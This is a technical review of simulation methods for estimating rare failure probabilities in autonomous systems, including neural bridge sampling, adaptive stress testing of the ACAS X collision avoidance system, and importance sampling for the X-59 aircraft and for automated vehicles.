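A score measures how close a run came to failure, and its gradient shows which small change to each disturbance would bring the run closer. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) uses gradients to move samples towards failure while keeping track of how probable they are. Moving every scenario straight along the gradient would squeeze many of them into a small space, and correcting their probabilities for this requires second derivatives, which usually take too much computation.

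They use a ladder of distributions instead. Each one is p multiplied by a penalty:

p(x) · exp(−β · gap(x))

where gap(x) is how far the score is from the failure threshold, and zero if the system fails. When β is 0 this is the base distribution, and as β grows it approaches the ideal proposal. Subset simulation is the version in which the penalty is a hard cutoff. The algorithm works up the ladder as follows:

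1. Draw scenarios from p and run them.
2. Raise β as far as possible while the new distribution still overlaps well with the old one.
3. Resample the scenarios, favouring those closer to failure, and move each one by a Markov chain method that follows the gradients of both the score and p.
4. Estimate how much total probability was lost in this step by comparing the samples on both sides of it. This is the bridge in the method's name.
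5. Repeat until a set fraction of the samples fail, then multiply the ratios from all the steps by that fraction.

A neural network warps each distribution into something close to a standard normal curve. Neighbouring distributions then overlap more, which makes the ratios more accurate. Training the network takes no extra simulation.

Sinha and colleagues compared their method with direct simulation and adaptive splitting, giving each the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator runs in most cases. The table shows the typical error over ten trials as a percentage of the true probability (the square root of the mean squared error that they report):

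| Problem | Failure probability | Direct simulation | Adaptive splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test function | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 7% |
| MountainCar controller | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| First rocket design | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Second rocket design | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| First racing driver | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
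| Second racing driver | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

In the rocket-landing test, 100 random variables describe the wind gusts. Neural bridge sampling was accurate enough to show that even the better rocket design failed more often than the target of one failure in 100,000 landings, and splitting did almost as well. In MountainCar, a simulated car has to drive out of a valley. Its neural network controller came with a formal proof that it succeeds from any starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues added a slight random starting speed, the controller failed about once in 60,000 runs. These failures form a thin, curved region that is hard for a Markov chain to explore, and splitting did worse than direct simulation.

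The method needs a score, a formula for p with its gradient, and the score's gradient. The racing simulator couldn't provide the score's gradient because it renders images, so the researchers estimated it from a surrogate model. The errors for the two drivers are still large, and the true values are uncertain because 2 million direct runs contain only about 19 failures of the second driver. The second driver's advantage over the first is nevertheless clear, although their average scores on the track are almost the same.

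### Choosing disturbances as the scenario unfolds

A sensor error that is harmless in level flight can be fatal in a dive. A proposal that applies the same distribution at every time step can't account for this, and a proposal that describes all 1,200 disturbances of the F-16 scenario jointly has far too many parameters to learn. Delecki and colleagues train a neural network that takes the current state of the simulation, such as the aircraft's altitude and roll angle, and returns a normal distribution for the next disturbance. The network only has to learn the distribution for one step at a time, and it can use the same rule throughout the flight.

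The weight is the product, over all time steps, of each disturbance's probability under the base distribution p divided by its probability under the network's distribution q, given the state at that step. A trajectory's probability also depends on how the aircraft moves and how its software responds, but those terms are the same under p and q, so they cancel.

Training minimises the same Kullback-Leibler divergence as the cross-entropy method but avoids a weighted refit, because the weights would be too erratic over so many steps. The algorithm keeps a set of trajectories, draws new ones from the network, and replaces an old trajectory with a new one with probability w(new)/w(old), or always if the ratio is above 1. Here w is the importance weight relative to a slightly blurred version of the ideal proposal, so that near misses also count. The algorithm then fits the network to the current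 set and repeats. For the final estimate, it pools the runs from every round and weights each according to the proposal that produced it. The pooled estimate is unbiased because each proposal was fixed before its runs were drawn.

The four test problems are an inverted pendulum (a pole balanced on its end) pushed by random torques, a car approaching a pedestrian on a crosswalk, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and the F-16's ground avoidance system. Delecki and colleagues gave each method 50,000 runs in each of ten trials. The error is the average distance from the true probability as a percentage of it:

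| Problem | Disturbances per scenario | Failures per 100,000 runs | Direct simulation | Cross-entropy method | Reinforcement learning proposal | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 500 | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Collision avoidance | 40 | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 1,200 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

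The cross-entropy method in this comparison used the same distribution at every time step. On the pendulum it learned to push in only one direction, although the pole can fall either way, and its estimates were consistently about half the true value. On the F-16 it did worse than direct simulation. The network learned to exaggerate the error in the measured roll angle just before the aircraft pulls up, which delays the manoeuvre. The cross-entropy method couldn't time the error this way because its distribution didn't depend on the aircraft's state.

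The true values are estimates from 10 million direct runs, which for the pendulum produced about 200 failures. That gives the reference value a relative error of about 7%, so the test can't show whether the new method's 6% error comes from the method or the reference. Most such comparisons have this problem, because researchers can check an estimate for a realistic system only where failures are common enough to count. All four probabilities here are above one in 100,000. For failures with a probability of one in a billion, where the methods would be most useful, only artificial problems have known answers.

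The method needs a score but no gradients from the simulator. It also needs the simulation's state at every step and a formula for the probability of each disturbance in that state.

A normal distribution has a single peak. If an intruder could cause a collision from the same position by either climbing or descending, the network's samples must concentrate on one option or spread over both, including the harmless middle. Diffusion models, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, can represent several peaks. In diffusion-based failure sampling, the tester adds random noise in small steps to the disturbance sequences simulated so far, then trains a network to remove the noise, with each sequence's score as an input. To produce new sequences, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, with a target score close to failure as the input. The tester runs the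 simulator on the new sequences, adds them to the training data, moves the target closer to failure and trains again.

Training a diffusion model to generate failures also takes only a score and simulator runs, and it suits a tester who wants examples of every way a system can fail. It is less convenient for computing a probability, because a diffusion model has no simple formula for the density q of a sequence it generates. The tester either calculates q numerically for each sequence, which is slow and approximate, or fits a mixture of normal distributions to the generated failures and draws the weighted runs from that mixture.

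## What does adaptive stress testing find, and is it a probability?

Adaptive stress testing (AST), like the diffusion models in the last section, produces examples of failure. It looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* why the search has to take probability into account. A tester can nearly always produce some failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve into the lane at the last moment, when no driving software could avoid the crash.

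### The reward

Lee and colleagues treat the search as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each time step, an agent observes the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends only on the current state and the action. In AST, the state covers the system under test and its simulated surroundings. The agent's action is the next disturbance, which the simulator applies and the system under test then reacts to.

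If x₀, x₁, …, x_T are the disturbances and s₀, s₁, …, s_T the states in which they occur, the goal is to

maximise p(x₀|s₀) × p(x₁|s₁) × … × p(x_T|s_T), given that the run ends in failure

where p(x|s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in state s under the base distribution. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum, not a product, so Lee and colleagues use these rewards:

- At each step before the end, the reward is log p(x|s).
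- If the run ends in failure, the reward is a fixed bonus, which may be zero.
- If the run ends without failure, the reward is −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failure.

The sum of the logs is the log of the product, and a larger number has a larger log. So among paths that end in failure, the path with the highest total reward is the most likely one.

A test problem from Lipkis and Agogino (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling*, shows the arithmetic. A drone flies for five time steps, and at each step a random disturbance moves it up or down. The disturbances follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The drone fails if it drops more than 15 metres, and its controller is broken, so it corrects nothing. The log-likelihood of a disturbance of x metres is −0.92 − x²/2. Three paths score as follows,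 with the miss distance in metres:

| Path | Sum of the logs | Outcome | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance at any step | −4.6 | Misses failure by 15 | −19.6 | −19.6 |
| Drops 3 metres at every step | −27.1 | Fails | −27.1 | 72.9 |
| Drops 15 metres in one step | −117.1 | Fails | −117.1 | −17.1 |

Without a bonus, the undisturbed flight has the highest total, so the search would return a safe run. With a bonus of 100, both failures score higher than the safe flight, and the steady drop scores far higher than the sudden one. The bonus, or the penalty for missing, therefore has to be large compared with the logs. Every failure earns the same bonus regardless of severity, so once the agent has found one, it can raise its score only by finding a more likely one.

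Some versions use a different reward, which changes what the search finds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) recommends a reward proportional to the log-probability, but for a car approaching a crosswalk it uses the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single variable is the number of standard deviations between a disturbance and its average. For the drone, five drops of 3 metres and one drop of 15 metres would then both receive a penalty of 15, so the search would not favour the five smaller drops, although their likelihood is about 10³⁹ times higher.

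### Searching over random seeds

The US Federal Aviation Administration gave Lee and colleagues the ACAS X software as a binary, a compiled program that they could run but whose internal state they could not see. The search agent therefore could not observe the full state of a simulation, or save it and return to it later.

Lee and colleagues got round this by using the simulator's random number generator, which computes its numbers by a fixed formula from a starting number called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same results. At each step, the search agent picks a seed instead of a disturbance. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the base distribution, advances one step, and returns the likelihood of that disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred. To revisit an earlier moment, the agent restarts the simulation and replays the same seeds.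 As in importance sampling, the simulator still has to calculate how likely each disturbance was.

The agent chooses its seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that programmers have also used to play Go. It builds a tree whose branches are seeds, and each run goes through three stages:

1. **Search.** Starting from the first time step, the algorithm mostly follows seeds it has already tried. It picks the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the average total reward after that seed, N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed here, and c sets how much it explores. The second term favours seeds with few trials. The algorithm also adds a new random seed from time to time.
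2. **Expansion.** When the run reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds it.
3. **Rollout.** From there the algorithm picks seeds at random until the run ends, then uses the total reward to update the averages along the path.

In the ACAS X tests, a point in the tree that N runs had passed through could have at most 0.5 × N^0.85 seeds, so the first step had about 320 after 2,000 runs. Without this limit, the algorithm would keep trying new seeds and never identify which of the old ones were promising.

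Random seeds produce disturbances with their natural probabilities, so each rollout is ordinary direct simulation. The algorithm improves on direct simulation by returning to promising beginnings. But neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the agent can't choose a slightly stronger gust. It is also unlikely to draw a very extreme disturbance. In 2,000 runs of at most 50 steps, it draws at most 100,000 disturbances, so one with a one-in-a-million chance per step will probably never appear. The method is better suited to failures that combine many mildly unusual disturbances.

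### What the search found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues simulated two aircraft that both carried a prototype of ACAS X. The sensors had no noise, and the only disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres, drawn from the encounter model built on radar data. ACAS X issues advisories, which are instructions to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. The simulated pilots always obeyed them, but took five seconds to react to the first and three seconds to react to each later one. A near mid-air collision counted as a failure.

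The search found near mid-air collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions, using 2,000 runs for each position. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X had told a pilot to climb but before the pilot reacted. The pilot then began climbing from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed its advice, but too late for the pilot to respond. In other cases, a pilot manoeuvred sharply against the advice during the reaction time before complying, or an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards the other as they were about to pass. Most of the near collisions needed several such factors at once.

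Lee and colleagues judged the sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than the base distribution implied. ACAS X alerts pilots to nearby traffic before it issues an advisory, which makes such manoeuvres less likely, but the simulator left out these early alerts. The most likely path under a base distribution can therefore be one that real pilots would hardly ever fly. The designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in such cases, but it would then raise more unnecessary alerts.

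In the other 82 encounters, the search returned a path without a failure. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible from those positions or the search had missed one.

With three aircraft converging on one point, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions, using 1,000 runs for each. Some exposed a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. Aircraft using ACAS X exchange messages in pairs to settle which climbs and which descends. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the others go around it. In these encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same advice, and they kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it.

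Lee and colleagues also compared the search with direct simulation on 100 two-aircraft encounters. They gave both methods the same computing time on a laptop, because tree search needs some computation beyond running the simulations. The search found more near collisions as the time limit increased, while direct simulation found none at any limit they tried.

### Where one system fails and another doesn't

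ACAS X was meant to replace TCAS, so its developers also wanted to know whether it would fail where TCAS would not. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators, one with each system, and drives both with the same seeds. The disturbances are identical until the two systems give different advice. The reward adds the bonus or miss-distance penalty for ACAS X, subtracts the corresponding quantity for TCAS, and adds the log-probabilities from both simulations. The search therefore favors disturbances that make ACAS X fail but not TCAS.

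Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each:

| System under test | Baseline | Paths with a near collision only under the system tested | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

They found it reassuring that the search turned up more failures in TCAS, because direct simulation had also shown ACAS X to be safer. In one set of about 6 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near collision was 2.18 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.74 in 10,000 with ACAS X. Both results favor ACAS X, but the ratio of 39 to 28 doesn't measure how much safer it is. Several of the ten paths from one starting position may be small variations on the same failure, and the search doesn't sample paths at their natural rates.

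The differential search was more useful for showing where ACAS X is weaker. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS, which helped halve the number of alerts in one set of simulated encounters. When an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast, the later alert can leave too little time. An overall failure probability would not show this weakness, because ACAS X gains more in other encounters than it loses in these. The search also found cases where TCAS reversed its advice just as the aircraft crossed, so each pilot's delayed response brought them closer together again.

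Lee and colleagues passed their findings to the ACAS X team, and the results became part of the case for certification. In September 2018, RTCA, which sets the standards for this equipment, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS.

### One path is not the total

Suppose that a system has one path to failure with a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others with a probability of one in 100 million each. The total failure probability is then 1.01 in 10,000. A perfect AST search returns the most likely path, which carries about 1% of that probability. The ten most likely paths together carry only 1.1%.

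Koren and colleagues point out that no other failure can be more likely than the most likely one, which "provides a bound on the likelihood of failures". This bounds the probability of each path, provided the search has found the real maximum, but not the total probability of failure. They warn that the search can get stuck at a local maximum. In the example, multiplying the one-in-a-million bound by all 10,001 paths gives a bound on the total of 1%, which is about 100 times too high. With a real system, nobody knows how many paths to multiply by.

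The most likely path may not belong to the most likely failure mode. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes AST's objective as finding "the *most likely failure modes*", but the reward scores single paths. If one mode contains a single fairly likely path and another contains thousands of less likely ones, the path in the first mode earns the highest reward, even when the second mode causes nearly all the failures.

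When the disturbances are continuous, the likelihood of a path is a density, not a probability, so its value depends on the units. The drone's most likely path to failure has a density of 1.7 × 10⁻¹² with altitude in metres, 1.7 × 10⁻²² in centimetres and about 1,700 in kilometres. The drone's probability of failure is 9.85 × 10⁻¹² in any units.

Lee and colleagues report a density for each near collision, which they call an unnormalised measure of how likely it is. The near collision in which a pilot started climbing from below had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Another, in which one aircraft turned while climbing very fast, had a density of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, although they describe that combination as very rare in practice. If that density were a probability, this one exact path would be more common than all near collisions under ACAS X combined in the direct simulation above.

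Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, conclude that AST "cannot generate valid failure probabilities". They argue that path densities are meaningless even for comparing paths, and that readers can mistake them for evidence of exceptionally low risk. Their claim about comparison is slightly too strong. If two paths have the same number of steps, changing units multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio still shows which path is more likely. But Lee and colleagues' runs stop at failure, some after 36 steps and others after 48, and changing units does change the ratio between runs of different lengths.

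The share of runs that fail during an AST search does not estimate the failure probability. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. A failure was a turn whose stated length did not match its angle and radius. In 5,000 runs each, AST produced 4,394 failures and direct simulation produced 5. The direct count gives a failure probability of about 0.1%, with a relative error of about 45%, and the 4,394 failures do not make that estimate more precise. Many of them differ only slightly, because the algorithm keeps returning to a failure it has found. Moss and colleagues also drew 5,000 routes from a database of real air routes and found no failures. Even the 0.1% therefore depends on the waypoint distribution, whose averages and spreads an expert set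 by judgement.

### Using the search to choose a proposal

Lipkis and Agogino, of NASA's Ames Research Center, have developed two ways to get a failure probability from an AST search. Their 2023 method uses importance sampling. AST looks for the highest point of f(x)p(x), which is also the highest point of the ideal proposal. The search therefore shows where to centre a practical proposal, but not its width or shape.

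In the simplest version, the tester takes the disturbance distribution and shifts it so that at each step it centres on the disturbance in AST's path. With a small probability ε, the simulator draws from the unshifted distribution instead. For disturbances that average zero, the weight at each step is

p(x) / [ε p(x) + (1 − ε) p(x − x*)]

where x* is the disturbance in AST's path at that step. The weight for the run is the product over all steps. Including the unshifted distribution means that no step can have a weight above 1/ε. Lipkis and Agogino used ε = 0.05, which gives a limit of 20 per step, but over ten steps the product could still reach about 10 trillion. The limit gives little protection in long scenarios.

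A path works for only one starting position, so Lipkis and Agogino also trained a neural network, which they call a failure policy, to give the most likely failure-causing disturbance from any state. The simulator draws a starting position at random and then shifts each disturbance towards the network's output. The network can cover several failure modes if each is the most likely one from some starting position. Where two are possible from the same position, it learns only the more likely one.

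Their test was a simplified landing in which an aircraft approaches a runway in ten steps while random gusts push it sideways. It fails if it arrives more than 1 unit from the centre line. It starts off-centre by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each gust has a standard deviation of 0.03. The aircraft does nothing to correct its course, so a formula gives the exact failure probability, 4.023 × 10⁻¹³. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million weighted runs, the estimate was 3.253 × 10⁻¹³, 19% too low. The reported standard error was 34% of the true value. Direct simulation would need about 20 trillion runs for that precision.

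The standard error is probably too small. Most failures in this problem start with the aircraft far off the centre line. Half of the failure probability comes from starting positions more than about 5.3 standard deviations out, and 10 million random starts contain only about one of those. The method shifts the gusts but draws the starting positions from their original distribution, so the estimate depends heavily on a few unusual runs. With different random numbers, the estimate could have been much less accurate.

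Lipkis and Agogino report that an incompletely trained network consistently gives estimates that are too low, so the tester has to check that training has converged. Accuracy also gets worse as scenarios get longer. They suggest taking an upper limit on P from a separate set of direct runs, but that limit is loose. By the rule of three, 10 million runs without a failure show only that P is below 3 in 10 million, which is about 750,000 times the true value in this test.

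### Starting a Markov chain from the most likely failure

Their 2025 method drops importance weights and uses the same kind of Markov chain as subset simulation. The chain starts from AST's path and accepts only sequences of disturbances that still end in failure. Over time, it produces failures in proportion to how often they would really occur. A chain that starts from an unlikely failure takes time to reach typical ones, so its early samples are misleading. Starting at the most likely failure is meant to avoid this.

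The chain still doesn't give P. A set of accident reports may represent all accidents perfectly, but it doesn't show how many flights ended safely. Lipkis and Agogino therefore use path sampling, a technique from computational physics. It uses the same kind of ladder of distributions as Sinha and colleagues' method:

p(x) · exp(−λd(x))

Here d(x) is the miss distance and λ is the strength of the penalty. Write Z(λ) for the total of this expression over all scenarios. With no penalty, Z is 1. As λ grows, only the failures keep their full probability, and Z falls to P. The rate at which ln Z falls as λ increases is the average miss distance D(λ) among scenarios drawn from the penalised distribution. Adding up the whole fall gives

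ln P = −∫ D(λ) dλ, with λ running from 0 to infinity

The tester can measure D(λ) by running a Markov chain with penalty λ and averaging the miss distances. The log of the failure probability is then the negative of the area under the curve of D against λ.

For the drone with the broken controller, Lipkis and Agogino ran the seed-based search for 100,000 runs, then 10,000 Markov chains of 1,000 steps each at randomly chosen penalties. The table sets the result beside the 2023 test:

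| | Landing test (2023) | Drone test (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| True failure probability | 4.02 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.85 × 10⁻¹² |
| Estimate | 3.25 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Error | 19% too low | 13% too low |
| Reported standard error | 34% of the true value | 0.575 in ln P, a factor of 1.8 either way |
| Runs for the search | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Runs for the estimate | 10 million | 10 million |

Lipkis and Agogino call the new estimate highly accurate. Its logarithm is close to the true value (−25.48 against −25.34), but one standard error either side covers probabilities from about 5 to 15 in a trillion. The earlier method's error range extended below zero. Working in logarithms prevents this, because a probability calculated from its logarithm is always positive.

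They also repeated the drone estimate with 1,000 random seeds. The estimator of ln P is unbiased in theory, but its estimates were too high by about 0.7 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 0.575, a typical estimate of P would be about 50% too high. Part of the cause may be how the method chooses penalties. It seldom picks very weak ones and gives them very large weights when it does, so a set with too few of them makes the area too small and P too large. Lipkis and Agogino have not derived the bias and list a formal analysis, and possibly a correction, as future work. They also want to study how the result depends on the scale of the miss distance, which the tester has to set by hand.

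In a second test, a drone has to hover inside a square while random disturbances push it. A sign error in its controller leaves two diagonal corridors in which the controller makes no correction. Ten million runs of direct simulation produced no failures. The search found the corridors after about 10,000 runs, and the Markov chain then generated many varied failures along them. Lipkis and Agogino gave no failure probability for this drone. They have compared their probability estimates with a known answer only on the landing and altitude problems, where the system under test takes no action.

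## What have these methods shown for aircraft and automated vehicles?

The landing and drone problems had exact answers, but nobody has one for an airliner's avoidance software or a self-driving car. Testers can check an estimate for these systems only by running a very large number of direct simulations or by comparing it with what happens in the air or on the road. Several teams have checked estimates against direct simulation, where failures were probable enough to be counted. Comparing an estimate with real operation is much harder, and it depends on where the base distribution p came from.

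### Where the base distribution comes from

Engineers have built encounter models for aircraft since the 1980s. A timeline by Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) includes models based on radar data ranging from 1,683 encounters at 12 radar sites to 427,367 encounters at 134 sites.

According to Katz and colleagues, the models made before ACAS X are pairs of Bayesian networks. One network covers the starting arrangement of an encounter, and the other covers the changes that follow. A Bayesian network specifies which variables depend on which and gives each a table of probabilities. Every step of an encounter is therefore drawn from a known table, and multiplying the table entries gives the probability of the whole encounter, which importance sampling and AST both need.

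Different models cover different kinds of traffic. When air traffic controllers are talking to both aircraft, their instructions link the two flight paths, so a correlated model generates the paths together. Pilots flying by sight without a controller act independently, so an uncorrelated model generates each path separately and then combines them. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* covers a public collection of these models, most of which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built from radar and other flight tracks. There may be too little data for new types of aircraft, such as air taxis, and Katz and colleagues note that modellers then rely on expert knowledge.

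For cars, p usually comes from naturalistic driving data, recordings of ordinary people driving. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate drivers in videos of traffic on Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, which the US Department of Transportation had collected. To get a distribution of drivers instead of a single average one, they trained several networks and fitted a bell curve to the 404 numbers in the last layer. Each draw from that curve gives a slightly different driver.

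O'Kelly and colleagues took only part of their p from data and chose the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds themselves. They placed all the vehicles within the same 40 metres of road, at 10 to 20 metres per second. The failure probability is therefore the chance of failure per run from that crowded start, and converting it to a rate per mile would require knowing how often traffic bunches up like this. The videos also show only people driving among other people, and O'Kelly and colleagues point out that such data can't show how people behave around an automated vehicle.

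### Collision risk between aircraft

These methods were first used on real software to validate aircraft collision avoidance systems. In importance sampling, the tester changes the encounter model to make near mid-air collisions more likely. *Improving Aircraft Collision Risk Estimation Using the Cross-Entropy Method* (Kim and Kochenderfer, 2016) used the cross-entropy method to choose that change.

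Direct simulation works fairly well here because an encounter model generates only cases in which two aircraft are already close. In the 6 million simulated encounters from the last section, the probability of a near collision with ACAS X was 1.74 in 10,000. That is about 1,000 near collisions, which gives a relative error of about 3%. Distinguishing ACAS X from TCAS, which had a probability of 2.18 in 10,000, takes around 2 million independent encounters with each system. This is practical when the simulator treats aircraft as moving points. Importance sampling needs fewer simulations, which matters more during development, since the ACAS X team had to repeat the evaluation every time it changed the logic.

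Regulators also look at the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Katz and colleagues report that it is internationally accepted as a safety metric, and that in earlier simulations, TCAS on one of the two aircraft reduced the risk by a factor of about 8. The ratio is less sensitive to some mistakes in p. If the encounter model makes every kind of dangerous encounter twice as common as it really is, both probabilities double and the ratio stays the same. The ratio can change if the model gets the mix of encounters wrong, because a system may handle one kind much better than another.

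The comparison with real flight is indirect. After the scripted test flights, line pilots flew ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months, which showed that the traffic alerts and the tracking software needed changes. TCAS and ACAS X also broadcast a report every time they advise a pilot to climb or descend, and regulators and airlines collect these reports. The flights and reports can show whether the simulated alerts are realistic, because alerts are common enough to observe, but near collisions are too rare to check this way. The rate of mid-air collisions per flight hour fell by a factor of nearly 100 between 1970 and 2025, but better radar and air traffic control contributed to this along with TCAS, so the accident record can't confirm the factor of 8.

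Some aviation researchers have preferred other ways to reduce the number of simulation runs. Thipphavong, in *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, studied a proposed air traffic control system by combining simulation with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures together cause an accident. The method ran more than ten times faster than standard Monte Carlo, and its risk estimates differed from the standard ones by only about 10%.

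In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents*, Romani de Oliveira and Musiak (2018) of Boeing argued against relying on the cross-entropy method. They warned that an optimiser tends to settle in a small part of the search space, and that the failures it misses can make the estimate wrong by many orders of magnitude. In their example, an airliner with a faulty altimeter descends between two mountain peaks, and the uncertain quantities include the altitude error and the time the pilot takes to notice it. Their algorithm divides the range of these quantities into rectangles instead of drawing values at random, simulates the flight, and keeps subdividing to find where the aircraft hits the ground. The failure probability is the total probability, under p, of the rectangles where it does. The p in this example is only illustrative (a pilot who takes 30 seconds on average,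 an altitude error with a standard deviation of 100 feet), but a tester who later revises it can recalculate the answer with few new simulations. The method suits only a handful of uncertain quantities, because the number of rectangles grows very quickly as more are added.

### Takeoff and landing of the X-59

NASA's X-59 is an experimental aircraft designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. Before its flight tests, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center used importance sampling to look for dangerous takeoffs and landings in a simulator (Ouellette, *Using Importance Sampling Monte Carlo to Analyze Aircraft Takeoff and Landing*). The simulator had 131 uncertain parameters for takeoff and 130 for landing, including sensor errors, fuel weight, aerodynamic forces and the pilot's timing.

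The X-59 is a one-off aircraft with no fleet data, so Ouellette took the landing distributions from a 1993 US Navy specification and adjusted them to the aircraft's design limits and to what the project's pilots did in a ground simulator. For example, he halved the Navy's spread of touchdown speeds. He also cut off the bell-shaped distributions at about 3.7 standard deviations so that extreme values wouldn't break the simulation. Any accident that requires even one parameter beyond that cutoff therefore has zero probability under this p.

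His proposal distribution involves no learning. Since he didn't know which extremes were dangerous, he gave most parameters heavier tails on both sides, using one setting for all of them. He chose the setting so that the median run had about a tenth of the weight it would have in direct simulation. This makes estimates for common events less precise. The weights still have to add up to about 1, so the lower-weighted half of the 2,000 runs represents no more than about 5% of the probability, and a minority of ordinary runs represents the rest.

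In the takeoff study, with no pilot to correct a fast rotation, the nose rose beyond an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) of 15 degrees in about 2% of takeoffs. Direct simulation with 2,000 runs would have produced about 40 of these events, for a relative error of 16%, and Ouellette acknowledges that his method is worse than direct simulation for events this common. The more useful finding was that errors in the angle-of-attack sensor accounted for 95% of the variation in the peak angle, because the flight software uses that sensor to limit the angle. The engineers can therefore concentrate their ground tests on the sensor.

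In landing, the aircraft lifted off again after touchdown in three of the 2,000 runs, and the weighted estimate of this probability was around 1 in 100,000. Ouellette calls the number probably inaccurate, and an estimate from three failures would have a relative error of about 58% even if all three weights had been equal. If the estimate is right, direct simulation would need about 300,000 runs to produce three such landings. Ouellette claims a smaller general saving, between half and a tenth of the runs, but he didn't run direct simulation to check either the saving or the probability. The three runs did show that the aircraft can lift off again if it lands fast while its nose pitches up more than expected, and he suggests that the control room watch for this in flight.

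### Cars that cut in, and cars that box in

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) brought the cross-entropy method to automated driving in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*. They simulated a car cutting in front of an automated vehicle, with p fitted to lane changes that the University of Michigan had recorded on public roads. They tested a model of an automated vehicle rather than a commercial vehicle. They reported an acceleration of 2,000 to 20,000 times, so 1,000 simulated miles contain as much danger as 2 to 20 million ordinary ones. Because this compares miles rather than runs, it includes the saving from skipping the uneventful driving between lane changes. Later papers listed in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) instead describe traffic with mixtures of distributions and with joint distributions.

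O'Kelly and colleagues aimed to test something closer to a complete vehicle. Their simulator renders the road as images and laser-scanner readings, so it tests perception and control together as one black box. Five simulated cars share about 2 km of highway with the car under test. The team tested two driving networks, one that relied mainly on laser readings and one that steered from camera images. They defined failure as a time to collision (the time before two vehicles would meet at their current speeds) below a threshold. They measured it from the centre of the car, so sideswipes scored as more dangerous than collisions at the car's front or rear.

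The cross-entropy method learned to surround the car under test, and to make the cars behind it about 20% faster. O'Kelly and colleagues report that it produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as direct simulation. For the laser-based driver they also ran 1.3 million direct simulations as a reference. The table gives the failure probability per million runs, with standard errors:

| Threshold (seconds) | Direct, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs | Direct, 100,000 runs |
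|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At the two rarest thresholds, the weighted estimate agrees with the reference and is more precise than direct simulation with the same number of runs. At the 0.19 threshold, it is 19% too low, or about 2.5 standard errors, while direct simulation with the same number of runs is almost exactly right. One likely reason is that O'Kelly and colleagues trained the proposal for the 0.14 threshold, so it may seldom sample some of the milder failures.

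The table also leaves out the 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000, that the cross-entropy method used for learning before the final 100,000. Had O'Kelly and colleagues used all 600,000 runs for direct simulation, the standard error at the 0.14 threshold would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the weighted estimate. Direct simulation would also have had a smaller standard error at the other three thresholds. So at a failure probability of one in 100,000, learning a proposal with some 500 variables wasn't worth the extra runs. It would be for a much rarer failure, or if one proposal could serve many versions of the software.

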